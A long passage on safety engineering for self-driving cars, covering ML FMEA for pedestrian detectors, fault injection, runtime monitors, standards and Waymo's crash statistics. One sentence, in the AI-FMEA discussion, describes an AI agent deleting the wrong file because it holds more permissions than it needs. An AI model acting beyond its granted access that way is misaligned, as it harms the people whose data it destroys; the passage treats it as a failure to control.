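An ordinary FMEA examines a system part by part. This works poorly inside a neural network, because no single one of its millions of numbers is responsible for recognising pedestrians. In April 2025, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues proposed in *Introducing The ML FMEA* that engineers analyse the process of making the network instead. The team came from Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries, and TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company. Their machine learning (ML) FMEA adapts process FMEA, which manufacturers use to find what can go wrong at each stage of production.

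The ML FMEA divides the development and use of a model into eleven steps. Engineers request data, collect it, import it, validate it and prepare it for training. They then train, tune and analyse the model, deploy it, validate it on new data and analyse feedback from its use. A template lists possible failures for each step, with their causes and good practice for preventing them, and the team adds its own ratings. Because the model is validated on new data after deployment, a carmaker would have to take "deploy" to mean installing the model in test cars.

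The table applies the method to four failures. Each rating is severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection, with each factor scored on the same scale as for the brake sensor.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Rating without control | Control | Rating with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few night images | Most collection drives take place by day | The detector misses pedestrians in the dark | 10 × 6 × 5 = 300 | Set a minimum number of night images; measure night-time misses separately | 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 |
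| Wrong labels | Labellers overlook people standing partly behind parked cars | The detector learns to treat such people as background | 10 × 5 × 7 = 350 | Have a second person independently label a sample of the training and test images | 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 |
| Water on the lens | Rain, or spray from a lorry | A blurred patch hides a pedestrian | 10 × 8 × 4 = 320 | Clean the lens automatically; slow down until it is clear | 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 |
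| Frozen frame | A software error makes the camera resend its last image | A pedestrian who has just stepped out does not appear | 10 × 2 × 8 = 160 | Compare successive images; brake if they are identical | 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 |

A shortage of night images is easy to overlook because average results hide it. Suppose the detector misses 2 percent of pedestrians by day and 20 percent at night. If only 5 percent of the test pedestrians appear at night, the overall miss rate is 2.9 percent, which may look acceptable. Wrong labels are even harder to notice. If the same people labelled the training and test images and left out pedestrians behind parked cars in both, the test will not count it as an error when the detector misses those pedestrians.

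Schmitt and colleagues also discuss dirty lenses and lost camera messages, but mainly as sources of bad training data. In a moving car, the same faults can hide a pedestrian. A process FMEA covers only how the detector is made, so the team also needs an ordinary FMEA of the camera, its connections and its software in use. The table combines entries from both analyses.

A template saves time, but a team still has to check that each suggested control would work. One entry in the ML FMEA covers poor feature engineering, in which engineers badly choose or transform the data a model learns from. It suggests documenting every transformation, which would help engineers trace a mistake but would not prevent it. Schmitt and colleagues describe their method as one part of a wider safety case and leave a demonstration of its benefits to future work, so they do not yet offer evidence that their reasoned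 checklist makes detectors safer.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, September 2026) proposed a broader version called AI-FMEA, which also covers AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It sorts failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the network and organisation around it. A shortage of night images is a component failure. If an agent deletes the wrong file because it has more permissions than it needs, that is also a conduct failure, and the suggested controls include narrower permissions and an independent check before each action takes effect. The paper's table lists causes, warning signs and controls but has no numerical ratings.

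### Injecting faults

An FMEA predicts what a control will do, and fault injection checks the prediction. Engineers can introduce faults into the detector at four points.

| Where | What engineers change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | The images that reach the detector | Add water drops to recorded images |
| Model | The detector's output or internal values | Delete the box around a pedestrian |
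| Timing | When images or results arrive | Repeat one image for half a second |
| Hardware | Values inside the processor | Flip a single bit during a calculation |

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) presents released software with 94 ways to corrupt recordings from cameras, laser scanners and radar, 41 of them for cameras. Engineers choose one of four severity levels and set when the fault begins and ends. The software labels every corrupted image, so they can check whether a monitor caught it. The accompanying examples show what corrupted data looks like but don't measure how a detector performs on it.

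Each test needs pass criteria that cover the car's behaviour as well as the detector's. A detector may miss a pedestrian in one image and detect her in the next, a thirtieth of a second later, with no effect on the braking. For the frozen-frame test, the team might require the car to detect the freeze within a set time, switch to the right fallback and stay clear of the pedestrian. The team should also run the same scene without the fault, to confirm that the car can handle it and that the monitor raises no alarm.

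At 30 mph (48 km/h), a car travels 6.7 metres in half a second. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 15 metres ahead just as the image freezes for half a second. The car normally takes 0.1 seconds to process an image and then brakes at 7 m/s².

| Camera | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Works normally | The car stops 0.8 metres short of the pedestrian |
| Freezes, with no check | The car hits her at 20 mph |
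| Freezes, and the car brakes after 0.1 seconds of repeated images | The car hits her at 6 mph |

The test shows that comparing successive images works but is too slow for this scene, even though it cut the rating in the FMEA table from 160 to 40. Even with a working camera, the car has only 0.8 metres to spare, which it covers in the time of two images, so a check that waits for several repeated images cannot prevent the collision. The team would have to add a sensor that the freeze does not affect, or lower the car's speed where people may step out.

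### Choosing the moment

Engineers have to decide when to inject a fault as well as which one, because a frozen frame does no harm on an empty road. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) showed how much the timing matters in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu in simulators. They counted a run as failed if the car came within one metre of the nearest obstacle in its path or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. None of the runs without injected faults failed.

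The researchers first injected 5,000 random faults over several weeks, and none caused a failure. The driving software received new images several times a second, combined data from multiple sensors and smoothed its commands, so most errors disappeared before they affected the car.

DriveFI, the program they used for these injections, can also select faults by using a statistical model of the driving software to predict which single fault, at which moment, would leave the car unable to stop in time. In under four hours, it picked out 561 faults in simulated drives with Baidu's software. The researchers then injected these faults, which took another 54 hours. Of the 561, 460 caused a failure, and 95 percent of those failures were accidents involving a pedestrian. Trying all 98,400 possible faults in a single drive would have taken 615 days.

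The deliberate injections used the same types of single fault that had been harmless at random moments, so their timing explains the different results. A fault was dangerous in only 68 of 7,200 simulated camera frames. Many of these frames came when the software had just registered a pedestrian or just started to brake. For the illustrative detector, this suggests freezing the image as a pedestrian steps off the kerb rather than at random points in a long drive.

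Longer faults needed less precise timing to cause failures. In a few runs, errors lasting 10 to 100 frames caused failures even though the researchers had chosen the timing at random. In one run, 30 wrong accelerator commands in a row left the car too little time to stop.

The experiment also tested a control, a separate network in NVIDIA's software that detected clear road. When the researchers deleted an obstacle from the car's picture of the road, NVIDIA's software coped better than Baidu's because this network let the car avoid something that its object detector had missed.

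None of the simulated drives had a vehicle following the car, so needless hard braking could never cause a collision. Uber's engineers had worried about such collisions. A test of the frozen-frame check therefore needs a simulated car close behind, or the most sensitive check will always look best.

### Newer experiments

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes simulations of six kinds of perception error. Missed objects, blind areas, phantom objects, delays and errors in an object's direction all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A steady drift in an object's position brought the car closer to it but did not significantly raise those odds in the scenario tested. Counting only collisions would have missed this effect, which is a good reason to record distances too. A frozen frame delays information and can also hide a person altogether, so it combines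 two of the harmful errors.

In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) searched for difficult scenes instead of corrupting the data. They connected a learned pedestrian detector to a simple braking controller in CARLA, a driving simulator. A search program then varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of travel. The failures it found included scenes with small child pedestrians, people crossing from left to right, and poor weather. Analysts would probably have listed children and bad weather without the search. The crossing direction is a more valuable discovery because it has no obvious connection with how hard a person is to see. A team could then check whether the training images show fewer people walking that way.

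Testing the detector alone would not be enough, because errors can spread between modules. Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 study that injected errors into a simulated car's object detection and its estimate of its own position. A statistical model in which one module's error could trigger another's fitted the results better than models that treated each module's errors as independent.

### Runtime monitors

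Tests will miss some situations, so the car also needs runtime monitors. Some faults, such as a frozen camera, are easy to detect. Electronic noise makes two successive images slightly different even when nothing in the scene moves, so identical images indicate that the camera has frozen. Checking only the time stamp would be less reliable, because faulty software might put a new time on an old image.

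A watchdog, which raises an alarm when a program stops sending regular signals, can catch another large group of faults. When Jha and colleagues injected 2,400 random hardware faults into NVIDIA's software, 7.35 percent made it crash or hang, and 1.9 percent silently altered the car's commands. A watchdog could therefore have caught about four in five of the faults that had either effect. None of the silent errors made the car unsafe in those runs.

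It is much harder to tell when a working camera is showing something the detector has not learned to handle. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection, where the aim is to identify inputs unlike the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. They distinguish what a detector has learned from the operational design domain. If the domain includes night driving but the training data contains few night images, a car can be within its domain while its detector receives images it has not learned to handle. A monitor that checks only the time, weather and road type would not detect this.

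The detector's confidence scores are not a sufficient warning of failure. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for laser-scanner detectors, notes that a missed object may produce no candidate detection, and so no confidence score to check. The monitor instead looks for unusual patterns in the network's internal signals.

In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) use a statistical test called SafeML to compare the red, green and blue channels of a new image with those of the training images. If the difference in any channel is so large that it would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time, the system treats the image as unfamiliar. They tried this on traffic signs in a simulated convoy to explore its potential for safety, not its real-time speed.

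With that threshold, even a perfectly calibrated test would flag between 1 and 3 percent of ordinary images. This may be tolerable for a car that reads a few signs a minute, but a pedestrian detector that processes 30 images a second would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

Engineers can reduce false alarms by making a monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real problems or take longer to detect them. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) sets out three measures for this trade-off: the delay before a monitor detects a change, the rate of false alarms and the average time between them. The last is the easiest to relate to driving. At 30 images a second, a rate of one false alarm in 10,000 images means a false alarm about every five and a half minutes.

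The team could require three suspicious images in a row before the car reacts. That delays the response, and at 30 mph the car travels 1.3 metres every tenth of a second. It would also remove fewer false alarms than a simple calculation suggests, because a cause such as low sun usually affects several consecutive images.

When unfamiliar images are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95 percent of the unfamiliar images and 1 percent of the ordinary ones. In 100,000 images, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so 91 percent of its alarms will be false. If each alarm made the car brake hard, the monitor would create a hazard.

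Unfamiliar images are also an imperfect sign of errors, because the detector may cope with a strange street and miss a pedestrian in an ordinary one. In use, nobody labels the images as they arrive, so the car can't count the pedestrians it has missed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry publications, explains that engineers therefore use changes in the data as a substitute for measuring accuracy. A team can partly test this substitute by running the monitor on labelled images and counting how many of the detector's misses it flags.

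### What the car does after an alarm

A monitor protects people only if the car responds suitably. Arshadizadeh and colleagues define six states for their convoy, ranging from normal driving, through caution and slowing down, to emergency braking. A separate state covers unreliable sign recognition, in which the car falls back on a simpler cruise control. This suits a vehicle following another one, but keeping a distance from the car ahead doesn't protect a pedestrian on the kerb. If a pedestrian detector becomes unreliable, the fallback has to either provide another way to detect people or reduce the car's need to detect them.

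If water on the lens means that the detector finds pedestrians reliably only within 10 metres, the car has to drive slowly enough to stop in that distance. With 0.1 seconds to process an image and braking of 5 m/s² on a wet road, its limit is about 21 mph. If the view through the lens gets worse, the limit falls until the car has to reach a minimal risk condition. The team would need to analyse that manoeuvre as well, since Cruise's robotaxi did its worst harm while pulling over.

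In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) discuss how a vehicle can recognise when it is reaching the limits of its domain. A car often has to rely on indirect evidence. In one of their examples, it treats the fastest setting of its automatic wipers as a sign of too much rain. They ask makers to examine what happens if the car recognises a limit too early, too late or by mistake. A car near a limit might also switch rapidly between normal driving and a cautious fallback state, so they suggest keeping it in that state for a minimum time.

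### Guesses and multiplied ranks

Critics of FMEA object that teams often invent the occurrence ratings. In the illustrative table, wrong labels rank first and the shortage of night images ranks third. If the team had rated the occurrence of that shortage 8 instead of 6, the shortage would have ranked first with a score of 400. The order in which engineers tackle the problems can therefore depend on a guess.

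Practitioners can reply that a team should replace guesses with measurements where it can. If a second labeller checks 1,000 pedestrians and finds that the first labeller missed 30, the team has measured an error rate of 3 percent. Measuring the rate of rare faults takes a lot of data. If 10,000 hours of recordings contain no frozen frame, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000 hours, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove eight hours a day would have about two freezes a day.

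The team also has to record how long or how far the cars drove. Pan and colleagues analysed cases in which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 such events and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's cars drove much further, so their rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox. A team that based occurrence ratings on the number of events would have wrongly given Waymo the higher rating.

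Multiplying the ratings creates a separate problem, because they are only ranks. If an occurrence rating of 8 means once a day and 2 means once in ten years, the real frequencies differ by a factor of more than 3,600, but the product changes only by a factor of four. A handbook that American and German car-industry associations published in 2019 therefore dropped the risk priority number. It instead uses a table to assign each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority for action, based first on severity, then occurrence, then detection. This avoids multiplying ranks, although the ratings are still judgements. Schmitt and colleagues cite a later edition of the handbook but keep the multiplication.

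The product is less harmful if engineers treat it as a rough guide to which row to discuss next. It becomes misleading when a company stops work on every row below a threshold such as 100. All four rows of the illustrative table fall below 100 after the controls, including the frozen frame, whose control failed the injection test.

### Failure modes that nobody lists

An FMEA can't include a failure that nobody on the team has thought of, but standard questions help people think more widely. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests asking about six properties of a learned component's output: accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness. For stability, the team asks whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. If Uber's engineers had asked this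 about their test car's classifier, they might have found that its labels could keep changing while a person crossed the road.

Lists of known faults help in a similar way, as do automated searches like the one that exposed the problem with crossing direction. STPA, described in the section on the 737 MAX, adds questions about commands and the information behind them. But Bennaceur and colleagues state that their search covers only the features engineers tell it to vary, and Hawkins and colleagues concede that analysts can examine only the conditions outside the domain that they can imagine.

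Combinations of faults are a further difficulty because an FMEA usually considers one failure at a time. Water on the lens and low sun may each be manageable alone, but sunlight scattered by water drops can obscure much of the image. Possenti and colleagues include such combined faults in their classification. But 41 camera faults make 820 possible pairs, and if each fault has four severity levels, there are more than 13,000 versions to test. Engineers again have to rely on judgement to choose the pairs that are likely to occur together.

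The practitioners' best reply is that an incomplete list is still useful. A control can work whatever caused the failure, as with the Cruise robotaxi, so a second sensor or a lower speed near pedestrians will help with some faults that nobody listed. When a new failure appears in testing or in use, the team can add it to the table and check for the same weakness elsewhere.

### Faults that simulators misrepresent

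A simulated fault may differ from the real one. Engineers can reproduce a frozen frame exactly by repeating a digital image in software, but water on a lens is harder to simulate because it bends and scatters light in ways that depend on the shape of each drop. A detector might fail on artificial drops but not on real ones, or the reverse.

The simulated car is also simplified. Jha and colleagues left skidding tyres out of the calculation that DriveFI used to choose faults, so the tool may have judged some faults harmless that would be dangerous on a wet road. Recorded images from real streets avoid artificial scenery, but the recording does not change when the software decides to brake. Engineers can use it to test whether the detector finds the pedestrian, but not whether the car would have stopped.

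Simulated scenes can also be unrealistic. Bennaceur and colleagues separate valid failures, which occur in conditions the system is meant to handle, from spurious ones, which occur outside them. This distinction keeps engineers from fixing problems that will never arise, but it also lets them dismiss inconvenient results, so someone independent should review the failures they discard. When the detector failed in extreme fog, the researchers took this as a sign that they had not defined the intended conditions clearly enough.

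Practitioners generally use simulation to find candidate failures and physical tests to confirm them. For the wet lens, the team could spray water on a real camera, drive towards a dummy on a closed track and compare the miss rate with the simulated one. If the two differ widely, the team should not rely on the simulator for that fault, although it may still be useful for the frozen frame.

### What the standards ask for

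Several voluntary standards and guides apply to such a detector. They overlap but cover different kinds of failure.

| Document | Scope | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of a car's electrical and electronic systems | Find the hazards that faults could cause, set safety requirements to match the risk and show that the car meets them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Analyse the development of the learned component and show that engineers applied rigorous methods and good practice |
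| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, including driverless cars | Make a safety case which argues, among other things, that the training and test data are acceptable and that the component tolerates variations in data |
| SACE | Autonomous systems in complex surroundings | Argue that the maker has found and dealt with hazardous failures, and that the system stays safe enough if it leaves its domain |

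The frozen frame falls under ISO 26262, and water on the lens falls under ISO 21448, its companion standard for functional insufficiencies. Possenti and colleagues likewise assign hardware, calibration and software faults in sensors to ISO 26262 and environmental effects to ISO 21448. The shortage of night images and the wrong labels are defects in how engineers made the detector, which is the main concern of ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 21448 also calls for analysing the training process.

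UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, and SACE, from the University of York, are both organised around a safety case. Both let a maker choose its own detector, tests and pass marks but require it to justify them. SACE provides reusable outlines for the argument and leaves development of the learned component to a separate York guide, AMLAS.

Schmitt and colleagues complain that the standards call for safe machine learning without prescribing techniques. They have an interest in saying so, since they offer a technique, but their example is fair. An ISO technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, lists FMEA of the development process as an option but gives little guidance on how to do it.

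A maker who follows all these documents still has to decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues assume that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe", and note that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from one under human control. Their guidance also covers only the work before deployment, so a maker needs other methods to check whether the detector is as safe on the road as predicted in the safety case.

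## Waymo's crash record and the case for learning from deployment

Critics of long pre-release analysis argue that a driverless car should enter service as soon as it is safer than human drivers. They say engineers would then learn faster, and the car would prevent crashes in the meantime. Most of the evidence for this view comes from Waymo, because it publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver. Its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

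### Experience instead of written rules

No team can list every situation that arises on city streets, but a large fleet encounters even rare ones often. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 10 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would encounter it about twice a year. Waymo says its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it would encounter the same situation about every two and a half weeks.

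End-to-end learning relies on experience more than any other approach. A conventional automated driving system uses separate modules to detect objects, predict their paths and plan the car's movements, and engineers write many of the rules that connect them. An end-to-end system replaces most of this with one neural network that turns camera images into steering and speed. Engineers train the network on recordings of human driving, look for situations it handles badly, and retrain it with more examples of those situations. Tesla and the British company Wayve develop such systems.

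Supporters of learning from deployment can point out that written rules have also caused harm. Uber's engineers wrote a rule that withheld braking for a second, and Cruise's engineers wrote one that made a car pull over after a side impact. A network trained on human driving would probably not learn either rule.

However, the network could have an equally dangerous weakness that nobody can find by reading its code. Recordings also contain few examples of the rarest dangers, such as a person trapped under the car. Engineers can inject fewer kinds of faults, because there may be no box around a pedestrian to delete. They can still limit the network from outside, for instance by capping the car's speed or keeping it still after a collision.

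### RAND's estimate of the cost of delay

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US non-profit research institute, estimated in their 2017 report *The Enemy of Good* how many lives could be lost by delaying automated vehicles. Their model compares yearly road deaths with and without these vehicles. The user supplies the assumptions, including how quickly automated vehicles spread, how safe they are at first and later, how much they increase travel, and how much safer ordinary cars become (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*).

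RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 scenarios they examined.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10 percent safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90 percent safer by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time until the cars drive 80 percent of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
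| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives than waiting in all 500 scenarios over the long term, and in most of them over the short term. In the table, the difference is 520,000 lives for a 20-year delay, an average of 26,000 per year of delay.

That yearly figure is a poor estimate of how many deaths a short delay would cause. In the first years, the new cars are few and only slightly safer. If they drove 2 percent of all miles and were 10 percent safer, they would prevent about 75 of the roughly 37,000 deaths a year that RAND cites. Most of the benefit comes decades later, when the cars are common and much safer. A year spent on hazard analysis would lead to tens of thousands of additional deaths only if it also delayed those later benefits by a year. That could happen if the cars improve only through public use, but engineers can also improve them in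 simulation and supervised testing.

The model also assumes that the cars are safer than people when they go on sale. Kalra and Groves acknowledge that there was no accepted way to show this for a particular car. Kalra thought cars should probably be released when their safety was somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry. While she worked on the report, her husband was president of Nuro, a robotics company developing autonomous vehicles. RAND disclosed this and says neither he nor his employers influenced the report.

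The argument still has supporters among road-safety officials. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complained that people expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo did the comparison itself, using methods its researchers had published in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data.

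The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over the distance Waymo drove. Waymo shows its 95 percent confidence intervals only as bars on a chart, so the intervals here are approximations based on the crash counts, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

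| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The first interval is wide because it is based on only three crashes, but even its lower end is a large reduction. Results differ considerably among the main types of injury crash.

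| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle hits the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles moving sideways | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash, following another collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
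| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, so its totals include some that its software could hardly have prevented. On 16 November 2026, in a crash not covered by the latest figures, an oncoming car hit a Waymo stopped at a junction in Phoenix and pushed it into another Waymo. According to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries, and police thought speed may have contributed.

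The comparison has weaknesses, but they seem too small to explain the whole difference. Waymo raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes nationally are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. A robotaxi also has no driver to injure and sometimes carries nobody, but this does not affect whether its airbags inflate, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

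### Outside checks and criticism

The best independent check of Waymo's crash record comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, though they relied on Waymo for the mileage.

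IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer crashes than people in Phoenix, 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than the 90 percent Waymo reports, but Waymo's figure covers only injury crashes and a longer period. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable may also have affected the San Francisco result.

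Findings by Teoh and colleagues help explain why crashes from behind fell least. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. A driverless car has less control over the second kind of crash, although it can reduce the risk by avoiding unnecessary braking.

Streetsblog USA called the human standard "way too low" in a headline, since the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's cars with drivers in general and with a stricter standard, people driving the newest cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than the first group and 90 percent fewer than the second.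 Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, but the study did not compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers alone.

The record also applies only to the conditions in which Waymo drives. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who note that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo acknowledges that the cities where it operates have no appreciable snowfall and that it cannot yet adjust the human benchmark for the time of day.

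### Deaths and the miles needed

At least two people have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. In January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck the rider. Waymo includes deaths among its serious-injury crashes and does not publish a separate death rate, because its cars have not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference from human drivers.

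The formula used earlier for school buses gives the distance needed, with r as deaths per mile instead of incidents per week. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below r, engineers need enough miles that the chance of seeing no deaths if the true rate were r, e^(−r × miles), falls to 5 percent. That happens when r × miles is about 3, so the distance is about 3/r. RAND used the 2013 US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a car would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower.

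A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need more than 12 years to cover the distance required if no one dies. Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in about 16 months. But one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

If the two deaths above are the only ones, Waymo's rate is 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.1 to 2.7. The true rate could be well below the human average or more than twice that average. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo, because the national rate divides deaths by the miles of every vehicle on the road, while Waymo's rate counts a death in full even when several other vehicles were involved.

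Showing a modest improvement takes many more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20 percent lower death rate would take 5 billion miles. The paper argues that RAND used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and it proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes.

In December 2025, Koopman called the RAND paper dated and said later work had identified further threats to the validity of such calculations. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the RAND paper did not mention two aerospace studies published almost 25 years before it.

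### What a software change does to the evidence

The miles calculation assumes that the death rate stays constant. When engineers change the software, they can count the earlier miles only if they have reason to believe the new version is at least as safe. This belief is harder to justify for a retrained network than for a corrected rule, because the effects of retraining are harder to predict.

If Waymo replaced its software every eight weeks, each version would drive about 32 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 121 injury crashes and seven serious ones, so Waymo could detect a version that had become as dangerous as a human driver. Deaths are too rare to use in the same way. Even if nobody died, Waymo could be confident only that the version's death rate was less than about nine times the human average.

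Waymo combines crashes from all its software versions. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total, that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, and that researchers routinely combine data on different manufacturers' emergency-braking systems. These are good reasons if the aim is to measure the service's effect on road safety so far. Waymo treats the safety of a new version as a separate question and tries to answer it before release.

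### How an average hides a hazard

A low crash rate can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose that of every 100 crashes human drivers have, 99 happen in common situations and one in a rare situation. A driverless car that had 80 percent fewer of the common crashes but ten times as many of the rare ones would still have about 70 percent fewer crashes overall.

| Situation | Human drivers | Driverless car |
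|---|---|---|
| Common | 99 | 19.8 |
| Rare | 1 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **29.8** |

The car has 70 percent fewer crashes overall, but the rare situation now causes a third of the remaining crashes. It could become 80 times as frequent before the car's total reached the human level. The people at risk may also differ from those who benefit, for example, if passengers gain most of the safety while children near school buses face most of the added danger.

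Breaking crashes down by type reveals some of these problems. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, and separates turns across another vehicle's path from other turns. But analysts need rates as well as shares, because a type can make up a larger share of crashes without being more frequent. Rear-end crashes account for 48 percent of Waymo's injury crashes and 17 percent of the human benchmark's, although Waymo has about half as many per mile.

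Even a detailed breakdown of crashes omits dangerous events that harmed nobody. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without a collision, so those events don't appear in the crash statistics. Categories can also leave out how badly the car behaved. A count of pedestrian injuries would include the Cruise crash as one event, whether or not the car had dragged the pedestrian.

### How Waymo approves a release

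Waymo says it decides whether new software is safe enough before releasing it, and does not rely on its crash record to do so. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes testing in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. By then, the company had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads since 2009, mostly with a trained operator in the driver's seat.

Waymo considers its test results in a readiness review. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company approves driverless operation when its methods support the conclusion that the cars are ready. It then monitors whether the cars meet the measures on which it based the approval. The standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, which does not require perfection and leaves Waymo to judge what is reasonable.

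*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) gives an outside account of Waymo's current process. Waymo defines hazards and sets acceptance criteria for them, such as avoiding incidents, completing trips and obeying traffic rules, and treats these as predictions until the cars are in service. Waymo says it evaluates every new configuration against criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operation, and separately uses a safety case to check whether the process itself is sound.

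In one test, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, a higher standard than the average driver, on how well each avoids collisions. In another study, the company reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Because human drivers had caused these crashes, the study could not reveal new kinds of failure that only a driverless car would have.

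Waymo also expanded in stages. According to IIHS, it started public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, and Los Angeles in 2023, followed by a limited service in Austin in 2024. Staged release limits how many people a hidden defect can harm, but a company still has to decide when to move to the next stage.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study with testers at several companies, found no universal threshold. One participant described staggered releases with mileage targets. Two said they looked for the car's behaviour to stay consistent as the miles accumulated. Consistent behaviour is weak evidence about rare dangers, because a fleet has about a 90 percent chance of driving a million miles without meeting a situation that arises once in 10 million miles.

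### How much credit the process deserves

Waymo's published figures show that its cars' safety advantage over human drivers has grown little with more driverless miles. It should have grown more if the cars had become safe mainly through driverless service. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an early study by Waymo's researchers, which found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million driverless miles. Over 271.3 million miles, the reduction is 82 percent. Comparing the latest totals with those Waymo published for March 2026 gives a reduction of about 83 percent for the most recent quarter.

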